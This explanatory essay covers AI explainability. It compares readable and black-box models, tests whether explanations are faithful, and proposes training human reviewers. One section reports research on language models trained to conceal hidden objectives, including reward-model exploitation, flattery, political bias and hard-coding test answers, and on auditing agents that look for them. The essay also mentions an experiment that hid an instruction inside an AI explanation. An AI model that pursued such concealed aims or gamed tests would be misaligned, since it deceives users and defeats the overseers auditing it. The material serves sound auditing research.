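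Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or missed payments. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if someone is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The long COMPAS questionnaire is also prone to errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

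Lending offers similar evidence. Chen and colleagues built a readable model from about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. It sorts 23 facts about the applicant into ten groups, computes a risk for each group and combines those risks. It predicted correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular black-box method, and 73.1% for the best neural network. These differences are too small to matter. XGBoost and the neural networks all did worse on the raw data than on the version the researchers prepared for their readable model, so preparing the data mattered more than the type of model.

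Black-box models sometimes perform better than readable ones. In the study by Selbæk and Hammer, black-box models averaged 0.917 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A readable model that adds up the effect of each factor averaged 0.900. The researchers attribute the gap to factors that act in combination, which such a model can't represent. Other readable models, such as the three rules for predicting arrests, can represent some combinations, so this comparison doesn't show that every readable model would perform worse.

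A larger difficulty is that many systems don't work from clearly defined facts. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where possible but consider them hard to build for text and images. Researchers are working on language models that are readable by design, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), but the most widely used language models are not. In medicine, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, in reply to critics, that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand how a system tends to behave, and can make doctors and AI more accurate together. That is a good reason to give approximate explanations to a doctor who can check the advice against the patient, but they are less useful to someone who needs to know why a model refused them.

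Rudin considers commercial secrecy the hardest obstacle to remove, because a company can't easily sell three rules that anyone could copy. Zhong and colleagues developed a compromise in which the lender uses a readable model but doesn't publish it. A regulator with access could then read the whole model, but the applicant would still receive a padded reason.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Even without legislation, reviewers can ask, "How accurate was the best readable model you tried?" For loans, where the measured differences in accuracy between black boxes and readable models are often around one percentage point, a lender that has never tried a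 readable model should have to explain why.

### The case for performance alone

Babic and colleagues share Rudin's low opinion of explanations produced after the fact but draw a different conclusion. They argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it reached its output. By justifiable they mean that there is an acceptable ethical case for how the model's use distributes benefits and harms.

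People can trust something without understanding it. Doctors still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. A simple, transparent program might allocate donated organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less.

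This second example also supports the other side. People lose trust in the program because they can read it and find the rule about the colour of a patient's car. If it were a black box, someone would have to suspect that the colour mattered and then test for it.

Babic and colleagues also compare AI with the courts. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in a ruling are sound and doesn't investigate the trial judge's private motives. They acknowledge in a footnote that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would be an exception. Credit law treats forbidden factors similarly. A refusal based on one is unlawful even if the applicant's debts would have been a good reason to refuse.

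Testing outcomes can be more useful than reading explanations for some purposes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* concludes that outsiders can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that they would often learn more by testing the decisions directly. A regulator who suspects discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and compare the results, without reading any explanations. A hospital choosing a program to read scans should care most about how often the program misses disease.

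Performance figures are less help to a person the model has refused. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so its evidence that the model is reliable is weakest for those people. A model with an excellent record may also refuse an applicant because a clerk typed 82% instead of 28%. That mistake would barely change the model's average accuracy, but a faithful explanation would lead the applicant to it.

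## Where do cases with a known right answer come from?

Measuring how often an explanation method is wrong requires reference cases, which are outputs whose true cause is known from a source other than the method. Reference cases rarely occur naturally, since people usually want an explanation because they don't know the cause. Researchers therefore make them by generating artificial data, building a network from a written program, or training a model to behave in a particular way.

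### Artificial data

Researchers who generate their own data know which inputs are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses such data to show how a faithful explanation can mislead. In the simplest version of its example, one input is a signal mixed with noise and the other is the noise alone.

Suppose a cockpit microphone picks up both the pilot's voice and the engine, and a second microphone picks up only the engine. A model has to work out how loud the voice is. If the voice is 1 and the engine is 2, the microphones read 3 and 2, and the model subtracts to get 1.

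| Situation | Cockpit microphone | Engine microphone | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice 1, engine 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The engine gets louder | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Someone unplugs the engine microphone | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The engine reading alone doesn't help judge how loudly the pilot is speaking, but the model gives the wrong answer without it. A feature attribution that marks the reading as important is therefore faithful. A lay reader who takes "important" to mean "related to the outcome" would wrongly conclude that the pilot tends to speak more loudly or more quietly when the engine is noisy.

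Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to detect an unusual reading. A patient who sees age high on the list of factors might think getting older raises the risk.

A suppressor can carry a lot of weight even when it matches the noise only roughly. In another of the paper's examples, the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its weights have this ratio:

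- weight of the noise input ÷ weight of the mixed input = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

With the variances that Haufe and colleagues use in their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01. The input unrelated to the outcome gets slightly more weight than the related one. This is a problem for readable models too, because someone can see both weights and still misunderstand the role of the noise input.

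*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for how common attribution methods treat such data. LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and Shapley values all assign some importance to suppressors, although Haufe and colleagues note that the Shapley result may depend on how the method is set up. Removal tests don't count this as an error, because the model's predictions get worse without the suppressor. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), counted an input as important only if it was statistically related to the outcome, and many popular methods did poorly.

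Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not enough for most purposes people have in mind. They favour methods such as Pattern, which relates the model to each input separately and correctly gives the suppressor no credit. That suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which microphone the system can do without. An explanation that states the input's role, such as "The model subtracts the engine noise from the cockpit recording", would serve both.

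An input's role matters just as much when the input is a person's sex or race. A hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute because doing so removes that attribute's influence from the other inputs. A high score for sex is a good reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't show whether the model is favoring one sex or correcting for the influence of sex on the other inputs.

Another limit of artificial data is that they establish what is related to the outcome, but not always what a trained model computes. For a linear model with two inputs, researchers can derive the best model exactly. Haufe and colleagues also describe a more realistic benchmark, in which researchers added artificial lesions to brain scans. The researchers know where each lesion is, but a network could be responding to some side effect of the editing. The benchmark would then mark an explanation wrong for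 highlighting the side effect, even though the explanation was faithful to the network.

### Networks built from a program

Researchers can be sure what a network computes if they write the computation themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The paper compares earlier research to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. A compiled network makes that kind of check possible, because anyone can compare an explanation of the network with the program.

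In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained another network to work backwards from the weights to the program. It recovered the exact program in more than 30% of test cases, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Thurnherr and Riesen count all the equivalent programs as valid. But an equivalent program may still be an unfaithful explanation of the steps, since two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways, just as there is more than one way to add 36 and 59.

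Compiled weights don't look much like those produced by ordinary training. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers 86 networks that researchers trained to follow a known circuit, a set of components and the connections between them. The training penalised any contribution from components outside the circuit. On these networks, an automated circuit-finding method called ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuit than a second method, subnetwork probing. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of a third method, edge attribution patching. Researchers would have had trouble establishing either result without knowing the true circuit.

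Explaining a component involves more than locating it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench with a test in which AI agents receive 84 circuits and must work out what each of 163 components does. The original programs supply the right answers.

All these networks run small programs, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gets closer to ordinary language with 35 models trained on real text. Their design lets only a fixed number of units be active on each pass. Researchers know exactly which units were active, so they can check whether a method for reading a model's internals recovers them. This list tells researchers less than a compiled program would, because it doesn't explain what each unit is for.

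### Models trained to hide something

Board members and officials want to know whether a large model has a hidden aim. Researchers can't test for that with a small compiled network, so they train a known behaviour into a large language model, then ask people or AI agents to find the behaviour without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was made. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford paper on reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal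 this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams discovered this hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same task. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits. According to Anthropic, agents with natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoders won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for reading the model's internals.

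The result depended heavily on the set-up. Agents that could search the early training texts often looked up "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoders gave them no advantage. Autoencoders applied to a later layer of the network produced descriptions of individual biases but none of reward models. The researchers also had to pick an agent that didn't know about the original exercise, because its answer had already been published.

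#### A larger set of planted behaviours

A single model with a planted behaviour gives little basis for generalising, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess. For example, one model flatters its users, and another slightly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

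Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for agents with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, without reading the model's internals. One tool that altered the internals to push the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

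A tool could also produce the right clue without helping. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable patterns detected the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a direct hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The answer key is also incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks the base model already had. An agent might find a real problem and get no credit for it.

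Kim and colleagues mark explanations against what a program does rather than what its makers intended. In their video-game experiment, they trained one program to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. They check an explanation's predictions by running the program, so the marking stays valid even if training failed to stop the third program from attacking monsters.

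On familiar tasks with tables of data, a language model can predict a program's answers from general knowledge of the subject, without describing the particular program. The unusual preferences also make this harder, because general knowledge of the game wouldn't reveal that this program refuses to fight.

### Are planted causes too easy to find?

Researchers call models with a planted behaviour "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other animals. The main objection to them is that planting a behaviour may leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice.

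The researchers gave each model and its original version the same ordinary web text, unrelated to the planted subject, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first five tokens was often enough to reveal the subject. When they amplified this difference in a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee. An AI agent that could consult these differences identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

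Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a narrow subject overlearns whatever its examples have in common. A method that succeeds on such a model may be detecting the narrow training, and could miss an aim that emerged gradually from varied data.

Minder and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts planted material weakened the traces considerably, though some models then learned the planted facts less well.

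Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy unreliable. They planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often with every method. They tried to detect the habits with activation oracles, the models that answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made a habit harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four.

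A habit was much harder to detect when a model learned it only from the answers of another model that already had it. The oracles identified such habits 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Working the habit into the developer's original training data also hid it well, and is probably closer to how a real fault would arise. Since the habits were about equally strong, these differences came mainly from how the researchers had planted them. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences, because changing the order of the data for one habit had little effect.

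The AuditBench results support the same conclusion. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of planted model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat. A supplier that tested its tool only on the easiest type could therefore report a good success rate even if the tool would make audits of other models worse.

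However, Szablewski and colleagues show that researchers can make planted causes much less visible, so the weakness comes from particular ways of planting them. Methods tested on planted models have also sometimes found natural faults. The autoencoders helped to explain Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, which nobody had planted. But this is a single success that the developers chose to report, and we can't tell from it how many faults the method missed.

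Failures on planted cases are probably more informative than successes. *InterpBench* argues that a method that can't find the true circuit in its networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The argument is weaker for models that researchers have trained intensively not to confess, since a natural fault may be easy to see. Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary questions were enough to expose the planted flattery.

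So a method's success rate on planted models doesn't estimate how often it would find a hidden aim in a deployed model. The ranking of tools may also differ for deployed models, because it changes with the type of planted model.

### Why deployed models have no answer key

Some questions about a deployed model have answers that people can check. For example, a bank can rerun its credit model on a refused application with a lower card balance and see whether the result is still a refusal. A model's hidden aim is harder to establish because nobody wrote it down, and the same behaviour may fit several aims or none. Šekrst and Geld raise the case of a model's belief that it is being tested, which is just as hard to observe.

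Auditors of deployed models may also have no suitable model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model that had a planted behaviour with a version that didn't, and the tools often did poorly without such a version. Many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart.

Above all, researchers can't count the misses in audits of deployed models. When such an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden aim or the audit may have missed it. If researchers planted the aim themselves, they know when agents fail to find it.

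A clean audit can give little reassurance. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit finds it in 15% of those, about the best rate for agents with autoencoders and no training data. If the audit never raises a false alarm, it would catch 15 models and clear 985, of which 85 would still have a hidden aim. A board that initially saw a 10% chance that its model had a hidden aim should therefore still see a chance of roughly 8.6% after a clean result. If natural aims are harder to find than planted ones, the figure would be even closer to 10%.

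## How can worked reference cases set a standard for reviewers?

Cases with a known cause can test both explanation methods and reviewers. A reviewer would study some solved cases, then judge new ones without seeing the answers. No regulator, AI laboratory or standards body appears to use such a set for AI explanations, so this design is a proposal. Most of its parts come from fields that have trained and examined human judges for decades, such as essay marking and medical licensing.

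### What a case contains

A practice case includes one output, a faithful explanation of it, and an unfaithful explanation that reads just as well. It also includes evidence showing which explanation is faithful and a commentary in plain words. In the invented example below, the case writers built a small program that picks housing-benefit claims for an official to check. They know its rule because they wrote it. The program flags a claim if the claimant's bank account changed in the previous 30 days, and it does not use the rent.

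| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Output | The program flags a claim. |
| Explanation A | "The program flagged this claim because the bank account changed 12 days earlier." |
| Explanation B | "The program flagged this claim because the rent is 40% above the local average." |
| Evidence | With the old bank account restored, the program no longer flagged the claim. With the rent cut to the local average, it still did. |
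| Commentary | "A is faithful and B is not. The rent really is high, and that might be a good reason to check the claim. But it wasn't the program's reason, because lowering the rent changed nothing." |

Many readers would find explanation B at least as sensible as explanation A. In other reference cases, the more sensible explanation should be the faithful one, so that reviewers don't learn to reject whatever sounds sensible.

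In the test, the reviewer sees new outputs, each with a single explanation and the evidence a supplier might offer for it, and accepts or rejects the explanation. Pairs of explanations are useful for practice but would make the test too easy. In the headline experiment described earlier, people marked down deliberately false explanations only when they could compare them with others, and a refused applicant gets only one letter. A fuller test would include cases where the evidence is inconclusive and the reviewer should ask for more, but the arithmetic below covers only accepting and rejecting.

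Case writers can check their work by asking some people to judge the explanations without seeing the evidence. If those people do better than chance, the wording reveals the answers.

### The closest existing collection

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models. Two experts labelled over 300 of them unfaithful, marked the steps at fault and wrote a short reason for each. The most common fault was skipping steps. The researchers built the collection to test automatic detectors, not people, but its labels and notes resemble the commentary a reviewer would need.

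The experts decided by reading, however, so these are not reference cases in the sense used here. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning can't be observed directly and use visible signs, such as skipped steps, as a substitute. But whether a chain of thought skips steps doesn't settle whether it is faithful. The experts' final agreement was high (81.0 to 97.2, where 100 is perfect), but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

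In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about images, six people rated the faithfulness of written reasoning. Agreement between pairs of raters was only about 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The paper calls faithfulness "an intrinsically subjective judgment", which may be true when people have only the text to go on. But whether the benefits program used the rent is a matter of fact, so the answer key should come from the known cause and not from a vote among experts.

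An audit of the *FaithCoT-Bench* labels shows why case writers should also avoid pairing unfaithful explanations mostly with wrong answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that 69% of the unfaithful explanations accompanied wrong answers, though the counts in the original *FaithCoT-Bench* paper put the share at 52%. Calling every explanation of a wrong answer unfaithful would have worked about as well as the best purpose-built measure. Only a language model asked to judge the explanations did better, and it was much weaker when the answer was wrong. A case set should therefore include faithful and unfaithful explanations of right and wrong answers in equal numbers, so that a reviewer can't pass just by spotting wrong answers.

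The other mistake is to produce the unfaithful half by telling a language model to pick an answer first and then justify it. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven models and trained detectors on the models' internal states. The detectors didn't recognise the unfaithful accounts that the experts had marked, though detectors trained on cases where a planted hint had changed the answer sometimes did. This result is about software, but people who practise on accounts made to order may also learn to recognise only those.

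### Learning from marked examples

Exam boards train essay markers on sample scripts that senior examiners have already marked. New markers mark the scripts, then compare their marks with the agreed ones and read the reasons for them. People who rate performance at work can be trained with a similar method, which psychologists call frame-of-reference training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies as an earlier review and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. A later experiment, *Rater training*, separated the parts of the method. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. This suggests that reviewers should commit to a verdict on each practice case before they read the commentary.

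Medical students also seem to benefit from explaining a case before learning the answer. In *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students diagnostic performance?*, students explained a clinical case to themselves, and some then learned the correct diagnosis. Those students later diagnosed similar cases better than the others did. The gain may not extend to different kinds of cases, so reference cases about loan refusals might do little for a reviewer who has to judge a safety report.

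Research on worked examples is also encouraging, though the evidence for including incorrect examples is weaker. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations across 55 studies. This means a typical student who studied worked examples would score higher than about 68% of students who didn't. Correct examples alone helped more than sets that included incorrect ones. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, found that erroneous examples helped only slightly more than correct examples or ordinary problem-solving, by 0.136 standard deviations. They helped more when the materials explained the error or prompted learners to explain it.

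Reviewers can still be shown unfaithful explanations, because they are learning to tell two kinds of explanation apart, whereas a mathematics student is learning to produce correct solutions. A case that correctly labels an explanation as unfaithful and says why is a correct example of reviewing. Research on learning categories is therefore more relevant. *Similarity matters* (2019) pooled 59 studies and found that people learned categories better when examples from different categories were mixed together than when each category was shown separately, with an average effect size of 0.42. That supports mixing faithful and unfaithful explanations, and the findings on erroneous examples support explaining each fault.

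### Has anyone trained people to judge faithfulness?

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked whether users could learn to assess faithfulness better, but did not test any training. They had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI's predictions. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Participants had read that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations mentioned things like the singer's "emotive delivery".

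None of the participants remarked that the AI could not have known this. That is weak evidence that they missed the problem, because only 23 of them answered the questions about the explanations and the researchers didn't ask directly whether the AI had the information it cited. A few did name musical features as the basis of the predictions. An explanation that cites information the AI didn't have is an unusual kind of unfaithful explanation because a careful reader can catch it without access to the model. A case set could easily teach people to look for it.

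Reviewers also have to read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which participants predicted which students would drop out of university. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants shown it didn't do so. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They had little reason to read the explanation with the instruction, because the AI had agreed with their first choice, and people who decided quickly were no less accurate. Skipping explanations may be sensible for this task, but reviewers who do so can't check whether the explanations are faithful. Someone who passes a test under exam conditions may still skim at work, so an employer would have to mix some reference cases into the ordinary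 workload to find out.

Training for related skills has had modest results. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that used guidelines and selected examples to teach people to recognise deceptive reviews. Each tutorial improved accuracy only a little, though 73.8% of 400 participants called the tutorial useful. The researchers suspected that people couldn't remember all the patterns after a short session. Reviewers would probably do better with a few questions they can keep in front of them, such as the six demands described earlier, than with a long list of warning signs.

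*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a role-playing exercise meant to help people resist persuasion by AI. Among 274 people, those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. An employer can't conclude from higher self-ratings that its staff have become better at judging explanations.

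Other experiments have also had people practice before testing them on new cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people made predictions on specially chosen examples, received feedback on their own performance and the AI's, and then took a test on other examples. They were learning when to rely on an AI, not whether its explanations were faithful. The husky-and-wolf experiment described earlier had three sessions of five practice images, each followed by a short test on new ones, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). No published experiment seems to have tested whether training helps people tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues found that untrained people did little better than guessing even at telling right answers from wrong ones.

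### Setting the pass mark

The most widely used way to set a test's pass mark is the Angoff method, named after the testing specialist William Angoff. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, the high-stakes tests that use it include the US medical licensing exam USMLE Step 1 and the General Medical Council's tests for some foreign doctors. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough, whom Angoff called the "minimally acceptable person", and estimate how likely that person is to answer each question correctly. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark.

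Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996) gives an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. The judges revised their estimates after seeing how they compared with everyone else's, and the final average was 73.8%, so a candidate needed 8 out of 10 to pass. The strictest judge's estimates averaged 79% and the most lenient judge's 63%, so the choice of judges matters.

Suppose a panel does this for 20 reference cases. It might put the chance of a correct verdict at 0.9 for an easy case and 0.6 for a hard one, with an average of 0.75:

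- pass mark = 20 × 0.75 = 15
- chance of reaching it by guessing = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

There are 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 two-way questions, and the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right. So about one guesser in 50 would pass. Unlimited retakes would weaken the test, since someone who guessed on ten different versions would have a 19% chance of passing at least one.

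The pass mark of 15 out of 20 is less demanding than it sounds, because someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would reach it on average. Twenty cases are also too few to measure ability precisely. A reviewer who would be right 60% of the time in the long run has a 13% chance of passing, while one who would be right 75% of the time, the standard the panel intended, has a 38% chance of failing. With 40 cases and a pass mark of 30, the weaker reviewer's chance of passing falls to about 4%.

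#### Objections to the method

In 1993, an expert report on America's national school tests called Angoff's method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended dropping it, partly because judges seemed unable to form and keep a clear picture of a borderline candidate. Cizek points out that researchers had hardly tested these criticisms. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, add that the definition can become circular, because the borderline candidate is the one who just meets the standard and the standard is whatever that candidate would achieve.

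Setting a pass mark is harder for reviewers of AI explanations than for medical students. Medical examiners have met many borderline students, but nobody can yet identify a borderline reviewer of AI explanations because no standard of competence exists. The panel would have to start by pilot testing each case on untrained people, and treat its first pass mark as provisional.

Cizek also describes the contrasting-groups method, which uses real candidates instead of imagined ones. Examiners give the test to people they already consider competent and people they don't, then choose the passing score that best separates the two groups. Here they could compare people who routinely run interventions on models with people who have had no training. But a passing score that separates specialists from beginners may be higher than a loan adviser needs.

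Burr and colleagues would decide what every candidate should get right by considering how important each question is, rather than how hard. This suits reviewers well. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, a reviewer could pass despite missing every case in which an explanation conceals the use of race, provided there were no more than five such cases. Burr and colleagues suggest that examiners could require a minimum performance on selected "red flag" questions, and cases of concealed discrimination are an obvious choice.

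### When unfaithful explanations are rare

A test with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations can make a reviewer look more reliable than they will be at work. The table shows how 1,000 explanations would be sorted by a reviewer who rejects 80% of unfaithful explanations and wrongly rejects 20% of faithful ones. The middle column assumes that about 26% of the explanations are unfaithful, the share that experts labelled unfaithful in *FaithCoT-Bench*.

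| | 50% unfaithful | 26% unfaithful | 5% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanations rejected | 400 of 500 | 208 of 260 | 40 of 50 |
| Faithful explanations rejected | 100 of 500 | 148 of 740 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 80% | 58% | 17% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three columns. When only one explanation in 20 is unfaithful, most rejections are mistakes because there are far more faithful explanations to reject wrongly. Overall accuracy is misleading here too. This reviewer is right 80% of the time, but someone who accepted every explanation unread would be right 95% of the time and never catch an unfaithful one.

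A test report should therefore give the two error rates separately and work out what they imply for the share of unfaithful explanations expected on the job. Cizek notes that professional testing standards similarly require test makers to describe how misclassification rates vary with the percentage of people who really belong in each category. However, the percentage of explanations that are unfaithful is usually unknown. The 26% comes from older models answering exam-style questions, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in one bank's letters.

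If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, the reviewer in the table would have to wrongly reject only about 4% of faithful explanations, down from 20%, for at least half of the rejections to be right. A short test can't show that a reviewer has reached that rate. With ten faithful cases, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 20% has an 11% chance of making no wrong rejections. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4% would take about 75 faithful cases with no wrong rejections.

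An organisation can make good use of a less accurate reviewer if a rejection leads to a further check instead of being final. In the right-hand column, technical staff would rerun the model for 230 explanations instead of 1,000, and would still check 40 of the 50 unfaithful ones. The reviewer's acceptances would be right 98.7% of the time, slightly better than the 95% anyone could achieve by accepting everything.

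### Keeping the cases useful

Once test cases leak, a high score may mean only that someone has memorised the answers. Examiners can publish the practice cases but keep the test cases secret and regularly replaced. With small programs, this takes little work, because the writers can change the rule and the applicant's details and run the program again. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key for errors. The public documentation of *FaithCoT-Bench* mixed up the meanings of its labels until July 2026, when the maintainers corrected it after someone reported the mismatch on a public forum. The labels were correct, but anyone relying on the documentation would have confused accounts of right answers with accounts of wrong ones. Examiners could reduce the risk of such errors going unnoticed by publishing each test case, with its evidence, after they retire it.

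Cases may also become less relevant with age, although their answers stay correct if someone keeps a copy of the model. A set written in 2024 would have had nothing about descriptions of activations produced by natural language autoencoders, which a board member may now find in a safety report. Each case should carry a date and the model's version, and examiners should add cases when suppliers start offering new kinds of explanation. Cases about the logic of evidence should last longest because that logic applies to any model. For example, an explanation that names the rent as the cause of an output is doubtful if changing the rent doesn't change the output.

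Suppliers may also learn from published cases. If the faithful examples all name one factor and give a figure, a supplier can train its system to write that way whatever the model did. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) examined how to create misleading justifications and how to detect them from the explanations alone, without access to the model. If a detector relies on wording, suppliers can learn to avoid the wording it flags. Writing the faithful and unfaithful explanations in each case in the same style protects reviewers against such imitation, because they can judge the case correctly only by using the evidence. It doesn't protect them against invented or selectively reported evidence, so they still need to ask who ran the test.

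#### Who should choose the cases?

A supplier that chose the cases could leave out those that show the faults its own explanations tend to have. Technical staff have to build the cases and confirm the causes, but they don't need to decide which cases matter or how many a reviewer must get right. Cizek recommends panels of people who have a stake in the result and relevant knowledge of the subject and the candidates. For loan refusals, a panel could include debt advisers and former applicants as well as lenders and people who test models.

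In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels so that they could compare each panel's pass mark with the true one. Except in very short tests, panels of about 15 judges with mixed expertise came closest, and larger panels added little. Panels of only experts or only non-experts were less precise. The advantage of mixed panels partly reflects the simulation's assumption that experts are stricter than novices, so the two balance out. Shulruf and colleagues say the results need confirming with real judges. A separate, practical reason to include people who receive these explanations is that they know which mistakes would harm them most.
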